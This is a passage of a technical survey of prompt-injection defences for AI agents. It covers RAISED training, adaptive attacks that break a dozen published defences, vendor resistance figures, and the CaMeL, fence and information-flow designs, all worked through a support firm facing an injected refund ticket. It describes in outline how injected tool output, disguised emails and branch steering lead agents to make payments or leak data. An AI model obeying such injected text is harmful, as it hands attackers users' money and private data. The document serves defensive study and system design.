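Dhouib and colleagues suggest that training constantly discourages the model from following instructions in tool output and seldom rewards it for following legitimate ones. Of seven tasks involving legitimate instructions in tool output, the original Gemma finished all seven, SecAlign++ finished three, and a version trained on fixed example responses finished none. The researchers chose these tasks to illustrate the problem and designed three of them, so the counts don't show how common it is. AgentDyn, a benchmark whose third-party content mixes helpful and malicious instructions, provides better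 evidence. With no attack present, SecAlign++ cut Gemma's completion rate on this benchmark from 61.7% to 45.6%.

Their own method, RAISED, trains a model to behave as it would have behaved without the injection. A frozen copy of the model first invents small tasks, each with working tools and an automatic check of success. In many of them, the tool output reveals a step that the task needs. The same copy then solves the tasks, and in separate calls it writes injections to insert into the tool outputs. At every point in a solution, the researchers record the probabilities that the frozen model gave to each possible next token. They train a second copy on the same transcripts, some clean and some containing injections, to minimise

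L(θ) = E [ Σᵢ D_KL( qᵢ ‖ p_θ(· | hᵢ′) ) ]

Here qᵢ is the frozen model's recorded distribution at position i, and p_θ is the distribution of the model in training. The text before that position is hᵢ′, with or without the injection. D_KL measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. The target qᵢ always comes from the clean transcript, so the model scores well on an injected transcript only by continuing as if the injection were absent. Legitimate guidance appears in both versions, so training does not reward ignoring it.

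On AgentDojo, RAISED reduced successful attacks on Gemma from 39.5% to 1.0%. The model completed 83.5% of tasks without an attack and 80.5% under attack. On AgentDyn, the attack success rate fell from 53.4% to 1.6%, and completion without an attack stayed at 60%. Completion depended partly on the choice of practice tasks. When the researchers stopped steering the model towards tasks that need guidance from a tool, completion on AgentDojo without an attack fell from 83.5% to 80.8%, about the same as with an existing public dataset.

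RAISED may help a stronger model only slightly. On Qwen, plain spotlighting matched RAISED's attack rate of 0.9% on AgentDojo, and the agent completed slightly more tasks with spotlighting. RAISED also preserves any mistakes the original model makes. Its method of producing injections may be another limit. The model writes them without seeing the user's request, so they are less likely to resemble part of the task. An attacker who can guess the request could write a more convincing injection.

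All of these results come from static attacks, meaning attacks not adapted to the defended model. Dhouib and colleagues also tried an automated attacker that learns from its failures, but in most runs it never had even partial success, so it had nothing to learn from. They rightly don't count this as evidence of robustness.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined twelve earlier defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They argued that most had been tested only against old attacks from public collections, or against general-purpose automated attacks with small budgets. A real attacker can study a defence and keep revising the attack.

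The researchers therefore assumed an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Depending on the test, the attacker could see the model's internal workings, its output probabilities or only its text. For each defence, the researchers picked the attack method they thought most likely to work. Some attacks used calculations on the model's internals, while others used reinforcement learning or automated search. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition.

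| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's task | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains on adversarial examples | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on examples that separate request from data | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains by preference optimisation | 96% |
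| Protect AI Detector | Classifier | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | Over 90% |
| Model Armor | Google's proprietary filter | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

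RPO and Circuit Breakers guard against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, while the other ten defences mainly address injection. The tests also differ between defences, so the table is not a ranking.

The contrast with the fixed attacks is more informative. Spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. MetaSecAlign comes from the same research as SecAlign++, so the 1.1% reported earlier for SecAlign++ on Gemma may be of little use in predicting how it would perform against an attacker who adapts.

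Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail but did not measure how much effort that takes, an important limit that they acknowledge. Their search against the classifiers also received each classifier's confidence score after every try, which a stranger sending tickets to the support firm would not see. The human results partly answer this objection, because participants beat every defence they faced despite having limited information and feedback. They succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

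Nasr and colleagues still think classifiers are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But many of the texts that got past the classifiers looked harmless, and a classifier strict enough to catch them would also have blocked much more ordinary text.

### How current models do

Developers have improved their models considerably since then, and some now publish resistance figures by setting and number of attempts. Anthropic's have been the most detailed. The newest figures in the table come from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8 in July. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, and the Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Gray Swan is a security company that tests models for several developers.

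| Model | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 0% across 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% after 200 attempts |
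| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 0% across 129 scenarios |

A figure for one attempt is a poor guide to what happens after many. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had the same independent 4.7% chance, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ

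That gives 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but the actual figures were 33.6% and 63%. Some scenarios apparently hold up however often the attacker tries, while others fail after repeated attempts. A builder can't work out the later figures from the first one, so the developer needs to publish them.

The setting matters as much. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in the coding test but eventually failed most of the time when it worked through a graphical interface. The support firm should look for a test that resembles its own use, since a coding result is weak evidence about agents that read tickets and attachments.

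Opus 5's results are an improvement. The Gray Swan rate more than halved between one model and the next, though the general test may differ from the one Opus 4.5 faced. No attack on browser agents succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is also impressive, though a test of that size cannot show that the true rate is zero. For comparison, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, contemporaries of Opus 4.5, had attack success rates as high as 92% in Gray Swan's earlier benchmark.

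But a newer model is not safer on every test. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. On coding and computer use, it scored between two older models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* emphasises the decline, finding that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injection and that the card gave this little prominence under a reassuring headline. A firm that upgrades its model should therefore check the figures again.

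### Attacks that look like ordinary work

Much of the improvement comes from developers attacking their own products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent. When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and uses the record of the attack to improve monitoring, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*. This addresses one of Nasr and colleagues' complaints, because the attacks keep changing along with the model. In the same month that it described the attacker, OpenAI acknowledged that injection may never be fully solved, Nolan reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025).

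Prompt injection attacks have changed as models have improved. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), by Shadwell and Spânu, explains that early injections could simply tell a model what to do, while the most effective ones now resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people. In a case that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email posed as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. It was designed to get an employee's personal details sent from the user's mailbox to an outside party, and it worked half the time in testing.

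Such an email, or a ticket like Birch's, contains little that a filter can use to classify it. Shadwell and Spânu compare the problem to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

OpenAI recommends treating an agent like a human employee in customer service. A company that lets its staff issue refunds expects some customers to mislead them, so it limits how much each employee can refund. Most of the attacks on ChatGPT that OpenAI knows of fail because the model is trained to refuse them. For the rest, a separate check looks for attempts to send information from the conversation to a third party, and either blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it.

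### Whether persistence always wins

Security researchers sometimes underestimate the case for relying on better models. A firm can switch to a model that is more resistant to prompt injection by changing one component. Such a model also helps on attack paths that nobody anticipated, which fixed rules miss. Most attackers are not research teams with large computing budgets, and other controls don't have to stop the injections that the model ignores.

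The success rate of known attacks puts no upper limit on the success rate of a new one. The success rate against the same MetaSecAlign model rose from 2% to 96% when the attacks changed. The attacker also chooses how often to try. Anyone can send the support firm another ticket, so a 2% success rate after 15 attempts is little reassurance if a wrongful refund is large or a leak is irreversible.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, goes further. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. It bases this on a decade in which researchers proposed defences for image classifiers and other researchers broke them. The same has happened with language models, without attackers having to work much harder.

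This is a reasonable bet, but past failures can't prove a claim about every future defence. Image classifiers are a partial exception to that history. Nasr and colleagues note that they gained meaningful robustness when researchers generated fresh attacks throughout training, although only against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI's automated attacker is closer to that approach than training on a fixed collection of attacks is.

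Some results would make the conjecture much less plausible, though no finite test could refute the word "always". The most persuasive would be a defence that holds up for years after its developers publish all its details and pay skilled people to break it. The success rate would have to level off near zero as attempts run into the thousands, including for attacks that pass as part of the user's task. It would also help to know how much computation a successful attack takes. Nasr and colleagues point out that encryption is secure because breaking it takes more computation than anyone has, and that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors offers no comparable security. The absence of successful attacks in 200 coding attempts against Opus 4.6 is the right kind of evidence, but 200 attempts are far too few.

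The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on the conjecture. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing limits on its actions outside the model, while using a robust model so that those limits have fewer harmful actions to block. This would make sense even without prompt injection, because a model can also send Alder's invoices to Birch by mistake.

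## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

An injected instruction does the most harm when the model that reads it also chooses the next tool call. A builder can split those two jobs, so a model that obeys an injection has little power to act on it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this, all following the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a consequential action. The principle covers the agent's answers as well as its tool calls, because an answer can contain a link that leaks data, as in EchoLeak.

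### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. Each of their patterns therefore limits the agent to certain kinds of tasks.

An action selector turns a request into one or more calls from a fixed list and never reads what the tools return. A customer service chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the page for changing a password.

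In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything except the request. If a user wants today's schedule sent to their boss, the model plans to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. Injected text in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the address, but it can change the body of the email.

Map-reduce suits tasks that involve many documents. The software gives each document to a separate model that has no tools capable of harm and may return only a restricted answer. If the task is to gather a month's invoices, for example, each model answers yes or no to whether its file contains an invoice, and a later step emails the matching files to the accounts department. Malicious text in a file can cause that file to be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it cannot affect the answers about other files.

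The dual LLM pattern is a more general version of this. It splits the work between a planner, which calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. When the quarantined model finds an email address, for example, ordinary software stores it under a name such as $ADDRESS. The planner can then call the email tool with $ADDRESS as the recipient, without seeing the address itself, and the software fills in the real address when it makes the call.

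In code-then-execute, the planner writes a complete program at the start. The program can call tools, send text to quarantined models, and use conditions and loops, so it can handle more situations than a plain list of calls.

Context minimisation mainly protects against untrusted users. Suppose someone asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to win a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query for current offers. The software then deletes the request from the context window, and the model writes the quote from the query's results alone.

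| Pattern | What untrusted text can still change | Tasks it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Which listed action runs, if the request itself is untrusted | Anything that requires the model to read a tool's result |
| Plan-then-execute | The content of a planned call, such as an email's body | Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads |
| Map-reduce | The answer about the document that contains the text | Tasks that compare documents, or that pass free text to a model with tools |
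| Dual LLM | Any value that the quarantined model extracts | Tasks in which the planner must understand the text to choose a step |
| Code-then-execute | Extracted values, and which of the program's branches runs | Tasks with steps that the planner could not foresee |
| Context minimisation | The query that the model builds from the request | Answers that depend on the exact wording of the request |

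Beurer-Kellner and colleagues matched the patterns to ten applications. The dual LLM pattern fitted five, including an email assistant and a software engineering agent. A customer service chatbot needed only an action selector or context minimisation. The support firm could use an action selector for simple requests, such as asking for a copy of an invoice. Birch's disputed charge is harder because an agent has to look something up and act on what it finds.

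### A refund under CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, introduced CaMeL, a code-then-execute system. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it fixes a flaw in the dual LLM pattern, which he proposed in 2023. Suppose a user wants to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Under that pattern, the planner chooses the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. Anyone who can write in the notes can redirect the document without adding a step to the plan.

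To see how CaMeL deals with this, suppose a manager at the support firm writes that, according to ticket 4127, the firm charged Birch twice for March, and asks the agent to sort out a refund and let Birch know. The planner reads this request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the ticket. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, perhaps this one:

```
ticket = read_ticket(4127)
claim = quarantined_model("Find the amount and reply address", ticket)
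refund(customer="Birch", amount=claim.amount)
send_email(to=claim.address, body="We have refunded the extra charge.")
```

An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and makes the calls. On the first line, it fetches the ticket and tags it with where the text came from and who may read it. (CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, though they differ from Hardy's.) On the second line, the quarantined model reads the ticket and returns an amount and an address in a set format. An injection in the ticket could make either value false, but the quarantined model has no tools to misuse, and the planner never sees its answer. The interpreter records that both values came from the ticket.

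Before executing the third line, the interpreter runs the refund tool's policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy as a Python function that takes the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. If the firm's policy accepts amounts only from the manager or the billing system, the refund is blocked or sent to the manager for approval. A similar policy on email would catch the address.

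A better program would not need the ticket at all:

```
charges = get_charges(customer="Birch", month="March")
extra = find_duplicate(charges)
if extra:
    refund(customer="Birch", amount=extra.amount)
    send_email(to=account_email("Birch"),
               body="We have refunded the extra charge.")
```

Every argument now comes from the manager's request or the firm's own records, so the calls pass both policies whatever Birch wrote. The record of permitted readers can also prevent leaks. If only Alder and the firm may read an invoice, a policy on email can stop the agent from sending it to Birch, even by mistake.

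CaMeL can enforce the rule that refund amounts must come from the billing system, but someone at the firm has to think of that rule first. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users must write and maintain these policies, and that people who receive too many approval requests start to approve everything. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't add more AI, but he is nervous about any design that requires end users to think about security policies.

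CaMeL also trusts the user's request completely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, consider this a gap because an outsider may trick an employee into entering a harmful request. The manager could make a similar mistake by pasting the text of Birch's ticket into the request, where the planner would read it.

### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, where it completed 67% of the tasks, according to Tallam and Miller. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two attacks succeeded. In one, the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a document that the attacker had changed. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's automatic scoring counted the quotation as a successful attack.

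Other researchers reran CaMeL in 2026, and the table shows how many tasks it completed without an attack. The first row comes from *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence and had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it. The second comes from Nikolaou and colleagues. Garby and colleagues ran each of the 16 banking tasks three times. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which also presents a rival defence, covers the tasks set in the messaging service Slack.

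| Tasks and planner | Completed with policies | Completed without policies |
|---|---|---|
| All 97 tasks, adapted code | 29 of 97 (30%) | – |
| All 97 tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 of 97 (51%) | – |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 34 of 48 (71%) |
| Slack, Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 of 21 (24%) | 15 of 21 (71%) |
| Slack, Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 of 21 (29%) | 16 of 21 (76%) |
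| Slack, GPT-5.4 | 5 of 21 (24%) | 17 of 21 (81%) |

With the policies on, none of the 629 attacks in *SecureClaw*'s rerun succeeded, nor did any of the 588 that ran to completion in Garby and colleagues' tests.

The policies account for much of the lost work. Turning them off almost doubled the number of banking tasks that CaMeL completed and roughly tripled the number of Slack tasks. A stronger planner doesn't solve this, because the interpreter blocks a forbidden call however good the plan is. With Opus 4.7, the rival system in *Language-Based Agent Control* completed 18 Slack tasks with its policies off and 10 with them on. The paper concludes that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". Some of the banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specifies.

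CaMeL's success rate also varies widely with the type of work. In Nikolaou and colleagues' run, it completed 28 of 40 office tasks and 9 of 20 travel tasks, but only 6 of 16 banking tasks and 6 of 21 Slack tasks. The two reruns limited to banking and Slack tested CaMeL on the kinds of work it does worst. The support firm's work probably resembles banking more than office administration, because most tickets end in a payment or a message to someone outside the firm.

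Garby and colleagues' figures also show how much the separation achieves alone. With the policies off, only 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded. In about two thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that the plan would never contain, so writing the plan in advance was enough to defeat it. The policies still matter, because these were the benchmark's standard attacks, which nobody had adapted to CaMeL. An attacker who knew about the fixed plan would try to change the values in it, which is what the policies guard against.

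Another, smaller drawback of CaMeL is that its planner has to write code for tool output it will never see, while an ordinary agent can look at the output and work out its structure. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to systems of several agents, found that the tool descriptions had to include the exact format of everything a tool returns. Writing these formats is a modest job that a firm does once for each set of tools.

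*Twin Agent* (2026) relaxes the separation to make it more flexible. One agent explores the untrusted material and passes short hints to a second agent, which performs the actions. A detector checks each hint for injected instructions. The paper's claim that the design is secure depends on the assumption that no short injection can both get past the detector and mislead a frontier model. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on classifiers give good reason to doubt this. The design makes attacks harder, but it lacks CaMeL's guarantee about which calls can run.

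### False values in a fixed plan

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection. Control flow integrity means that untrusted text can't change which calls a program contains, their order or the conditions attached to them. Data flow security means that untrusted text can't corrupt the values that go into those calls and conditions. A fixed plan provides only control flow integrity. In the support firm's case, the plan may correctly contain one refund and one email but still refund the wrong amount or email the wrong person.

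Policies catch many false values, but not when the user has given the untrusted source control. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planner can approve certain uses of untrusted data before any reading starts. Across three models, it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as the file instructed, and the agent followed a false payment request that the attacker had put there. Tracking the source of the payment details would not have exposed the attack, because they came from the file the user had named. Only a check on the payment itself could have helped.

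The same banking tasks also showed that a plan limits an attacker only if its steps are specific. One task is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies off, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that went through the instructions in the file and called the matching tool for each. This recreated the ordinary agent loop inside the fixed program and allowed two attacks to succeed.

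Conditions in the plan create a similar risk. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner cannot see the screen, so it writes a program with a branch for each situation it expects. At each branching point, a quarantined model checks the screen, for example to see whether a cookie notice is visible, and the software follows the matching branch. In an attack they call branch steering, the researchers made an advertisement look like a cookie notice. The agent followed its plan, clicked to dismiss the notice, and ended up on an attacker's site. The researchers tried two safeguards, one that compared the screen with the page's underlying code and one that consulted a second model, but their attacks got past both.

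These plans are also long. An average AgentDojo plan had about 5 tool calls and 4 branches, while an average plan for computer use had 41 calls and 40 branches, and about half of each plan was fallback steps that did not run. The agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended one. A version based on FIDES, a related system that calls the planner at every step, used 29.6 times as many. Foerster and colleagues report that the protected agent kept up to 57% of the original performance when given five attempts at each of the 109 tasks that the undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. It solved 28% of them on the first attempt.

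A branch is less dangerous when the actions in it are harmless. If the firm's program opens a billing query when a ticket mentions a duplicate charge and sends a standard reply otherwise, Birch can trigger the query by falsely claiming a duplicate charge, but the refund still depends on the billing records. Foerster and colleagues also point out that attacks get harder as they require more false answers in combination.

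The interpreter can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could lose track of secret information that affected which branch a program took, and that inserting an untrusted value into text could make the result count as trusted. The second flaw could let a false amount past the refund policy. Both flaws are in how CaMeL tracks data, and fixing them would not require a different design.

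A policy that checks one call at a time also can't express rules about a whole task, such as requiring every refund to follow a billing query or every open ticket to eventually get a reply. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the plan into a model of all its possible paths and check such rules before any tool runs. In a test with seven unsafe plans for a security team, their check caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This difference is expected, because they chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. The practical advantage of an early check is that it rejects a plan before anything has happened, whereas CaMeL may reject it halfway through, for example after it has sent an email.

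### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Benchmarks can't show that every attack fails. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, uses mathematical proof instead, which requires a definition of a secure agent. The definition can't simply require that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's private data, because that would rule out useful agents. For example, if Alice tells her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, the assistant must disclose private data to follow her instructions.

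Dongol compares the real agent with a reference agent whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agents are otherwise the same, and both run the same plan under the same monitor, software that allows or denies each tool call and each read of untrusted content. The real agent is "relatively secure" if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

To define a leak, take two runs, r₁ and r₂, that start with different private data. Let Act(r) be what the attacker sends during a run and Obs(r) what the attacker observes. The runs leak the difference between the two sets of data if

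Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

Suppose the attacker sends the same messages in two runs of the real agent and gets different results. There must then be two runs of the reference agent, with the same private data as the real runs, that also leak the difference. The attacker may send the reference agent different messages.

Suppose an outsider's email tells Alice's assistant to send her calendar, and the model obeys even though the email doesn't ask for a meeting. The outsider could have got the calendar anyway by asking for a meeting, so this is not a new leak. It would be a new leak if the email also made the assistant send a password reset code, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

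Suppose an agent's task is to tell outsiders whether their guess at a secret number is right. Oddly, the definition counts an injection that makes the agent reveal the whole number as relatively secure, because for any two numbers some guess would tell them apart. Dongol gives a stricter definition that rules this out, and the main theorem holds under that one too.

### The fence theorem

A fence is a rule that withdraws tools from an agent once it reads untrusted content. In Dongol's simplest example, Alice asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent knows her account number and can fetch web pages. An injection in the email could make the agent fetch a web address that contains the account number, which would send it to whoever runs the site. With a fence, the monitor withdraws the fetching tool when the agent reads the email. The model may still attempt the call, but the monitor refuses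 it. Alice still gets her summary, which doesn't require the tool.

The fence theorem generalises this. Suppose that when the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. Then the agent is relatively secure, regardless of the plan or which text the model treats as an instruction. Dongol checked the proof with Isabelle, a program that verifies each logical step. The table gives the theorem's conditions and the reason for each.

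| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted | Without a plan there is no reference agent for comparison |
| The fence withdraws every tool that an injection could call | An injection can use any tool that remains |
| The tools stay withdrawn | The old email is still in the context window, and the model may obey it later |
| Each injection causes a single tool call | A longer injected program could overwrite a value that the plan later sends |
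| The moments at which the model obeys follow a schedule fixed in advance | The proof does not cover a model that decides whether to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's refusals |
| The attacker sees the content and order of messages, but not their timing or the monitor's refusals | A delay or an error message can reveal information |

The theorem applies to runs that end. For an agent that runs indefinitely, Dongol adds the condition that the model can't keep following injected instructions forever. The comparison covers only runs in which the attacker receives the same number of messages between reads, so it can miss information leaked only by the number of messages.

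The surrounding software must also meet some conditions. Every call and every read must go through the monitor. Showing an answer to the user must have no effect that an attacker can observe, such as loading an image, a condition that was broken in EchoLeak. Outsiders must not be able to add content to the sources that the plan treats as trusted, which rules out a calendar that accepts invitations from anyone.

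The timing of the fence is critical. Suppose an agent at the support firm reads Birch's ticket and then Birch's bank details, and has a tool for sending email. Dongol considers three points at which the plan could withdraw the email tool:

| Fence | Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Ticket, bank details, fence | An injected email can send the bank details before the fence |
| Middle | Ticket, fence, bank details | An injected email can send anything the agent already held, such as data from an earlier session |
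| Early | Fence, ticket, bank details | No injected email can leave |

The middle fence fails if the agent starts work with anything private in memory. Otherwise it seems safe, because the agent no longer has an email tool when it reads the bank details. An automatic fence has the same effect as an early one, because the monitor removes the tools when it admits the first untrusted text.

However, a fence blocks any task that must send something after reading. A fence on email would stop the support firm's agents from answering tickets, which is their main job. Dongol's definition doesn't count this loss, because the reference agent loses the same tool. A monitor that refused every call would be perfectly secure by that definition, so the firm has to measure completed tasks separately.

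The firm can restore the tools between tickets. Dongol proves that this is safe if a fresh session first clears everything the model retains from untrusted content. The old text must not stay in the context window, and the agent must not retrieve a stored memory of it. Restoring the tools between tickets still doesn't let the agent reply to the ticket it has just read.

Dongol also examined simple models of dual LLM agents. Without tags on the data, the quarantined model can copy the user's private notes into an answer that the plan then sends out. With tags like CaMeL's and a monitor that blocks private values from being sent, the agent is relatively secure however the quarantined model behaves, but the monitor also blocks the honest reply. CaMeL's low completion rates in banking and Slack show the same trade-off in practice. Even with tags, an agent can leak information if its plan chooses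 between two harmless messages based on a corrupted answer, because the choice itself reveals something. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to prevent this. It had almost no downside on the Slack tasks, where *Language-Based Agent Control* found nearly the same results in both modes.

### Approving a tool or approving an exact call

With a person's approval, an agent that has read untrusted content can use a tool that a fence would forbid. How much protection the approval gives depends on what the person approves.

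Suppose the support manager reads a proposed reply to Birch and approves sending one email. If the monitor records only that the agent may send one email, an instruction injected in the ticket can make the model send Birch some of Alder's data before the plan sends the reply. The monitor allows that email, then blocks the reply the manager approved because the approval has already been used. A limit on the number of calls has the same weakness, unless the plan uses up the limit before it reads anything untrusted.

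If the manager instead approves an exact call, including the recipient and every word of the message, the monitor allows only that call. An injected email gets through only if it is identical to the approved one, in which case Birch receives the message the manager wanted to send. Dongol proves that every approved reply eventually goes out and that no other message does, as long as injections can only try to send messages and the model doesn't obey them forever.

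An attacker who can time the messages can still learn a small amount of private information. An injection could make the agent try to send a private value as its message. If that value matches the approved reply, the reply is sent slightly early, and the attacker learns that the two are the same. This is a minor concern for most firms, though it could matter if the reply were a short code or a yes or no.

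Exact approval ensures that the agent sends what the manager saw, but the content may still be false. If the proposed refund contains an inflated amount from Birch's ticket and the manager approves it, the monitor will let the refund through. The approval request should therefore show both the amount and where it came from. The firm should also reserve approvals for calls that matter, because people quickly tire of them.

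### Agents outside the proof

Dongol's proof covers only leaks of private data. It does not cover an injection that makes an agent act without revealing anything, and a wrongful refund to Birch may be such a case. A fence that withdraws the refund tool would still block an injected refund, because the monitor refuses the call, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The proof also leaves out tools whose reply depends on the call, such as a search engine that the attacker runs, and it assumes that the planner's plan is correct.

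The proof also doesn't cover agents without a fixed plan, including the ordinary agent loop, because they have no plan for a reference agent to follow. Such an agent can still have a fence, and withdrawing its tools would still limit what it can do.

It also doesn't cover multi-agent systems. The support firm could put a fence on the reading agent, which needs no tools after opening a ticket, but the planning agent would then receive a summary that the ticket may have influenced. If the firm treats that summary as untrusted, the planning agent loses its tools when the summary arrives, and the acting agent loses its tools when it receives the decision, so the firm can't pay any refund. If the firm treats the summary as trusted, the ticket can influence an agent that still has all its tools.

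## Labelling data and checking where it flows

A fence withdraws all of an agent's tools at once, including the one the planning agent needs to tell Birch that the firm is looking into the charge. Information-flow control, a security technique from the 1970s, checks each tool call separately. Software labels every piece of data, works out new labels as agents combine data, and compares the labels with a rule before each call. The planning agent can keep its tools, and the software blocks only the calls that break a rule.

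### Two scales and a rule for combining labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label data for integrity and confidentiality. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have tampered with the data. The confidentiality label is public or secret. A billing record might be trusted and secret, while a stranger's web page is untrusted and public.

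Data that an agent derives from other data takes the more restrictive label on each scale. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the rule for data z derived from x and y as

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. If an agent combines a trusted, secret billing record with an untrusted, public web page, the result is untrusted and secret, because untrusted overrides trusted and secret overrides public.

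In ordinary code, an analyst can often work out which inputs affected a result. This is much harder with a language model, so the usual approach is to give the output the join of the labels of everything in the context window. In *SPA* (2026), even a quarantined model's answer inherits the labels of its inputs and of the conditions that led to the call, so an attacker can't use the model to make untrusted text look trusted.

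A single "secret" label is too crude for a firm with two customers, because Birch's invoices are secret from Alder but not from Birch. A label can instead list the permitted readers. Someone may read combined data only if they may read all of its parts, so a join takes the intersection of the lists:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Integrity labels can work similarly, by listing everyone who could have written the data. When data is combined, the result takes the union of the lists, since anyone who could have altered one part could have altered the result.

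### Checking a refund and an email

Suppose the planning agent reads a ticket from Alder and then, in the same session, opens Birch's account record to deal with the disputed charge for March. The table shows each item's label. The agent starts with its instructions and the manager's request, which Costa and colleagues treat as trusted and public by default.

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
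|---|---|---|
| The planning agent's starting state | Trusted | Everyone |
| Alder's ticket | Untrusted | Alder and the firm |
| Birch's account record | Trusted | Birch and the firm |
| All three combined | Untrusted | The firm |

The firm can check calls against two rules from the same paper. The integrity rule permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted could have influenced it. The confidentiality rule permits data to leave only if every recipient is on the data's list of permitted readers.

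A refund to Birch breaks the integrity rule, because Alder's ticket might have influenced the agent's decision. An email to Birch breaks the confidentiality rule, because it might contain something from Alder's ticket. If the agent starts a new session and opens only Birch's record, the combined label marks the data as trusted and lists Birch and the firm as its readers, so both calls pass.

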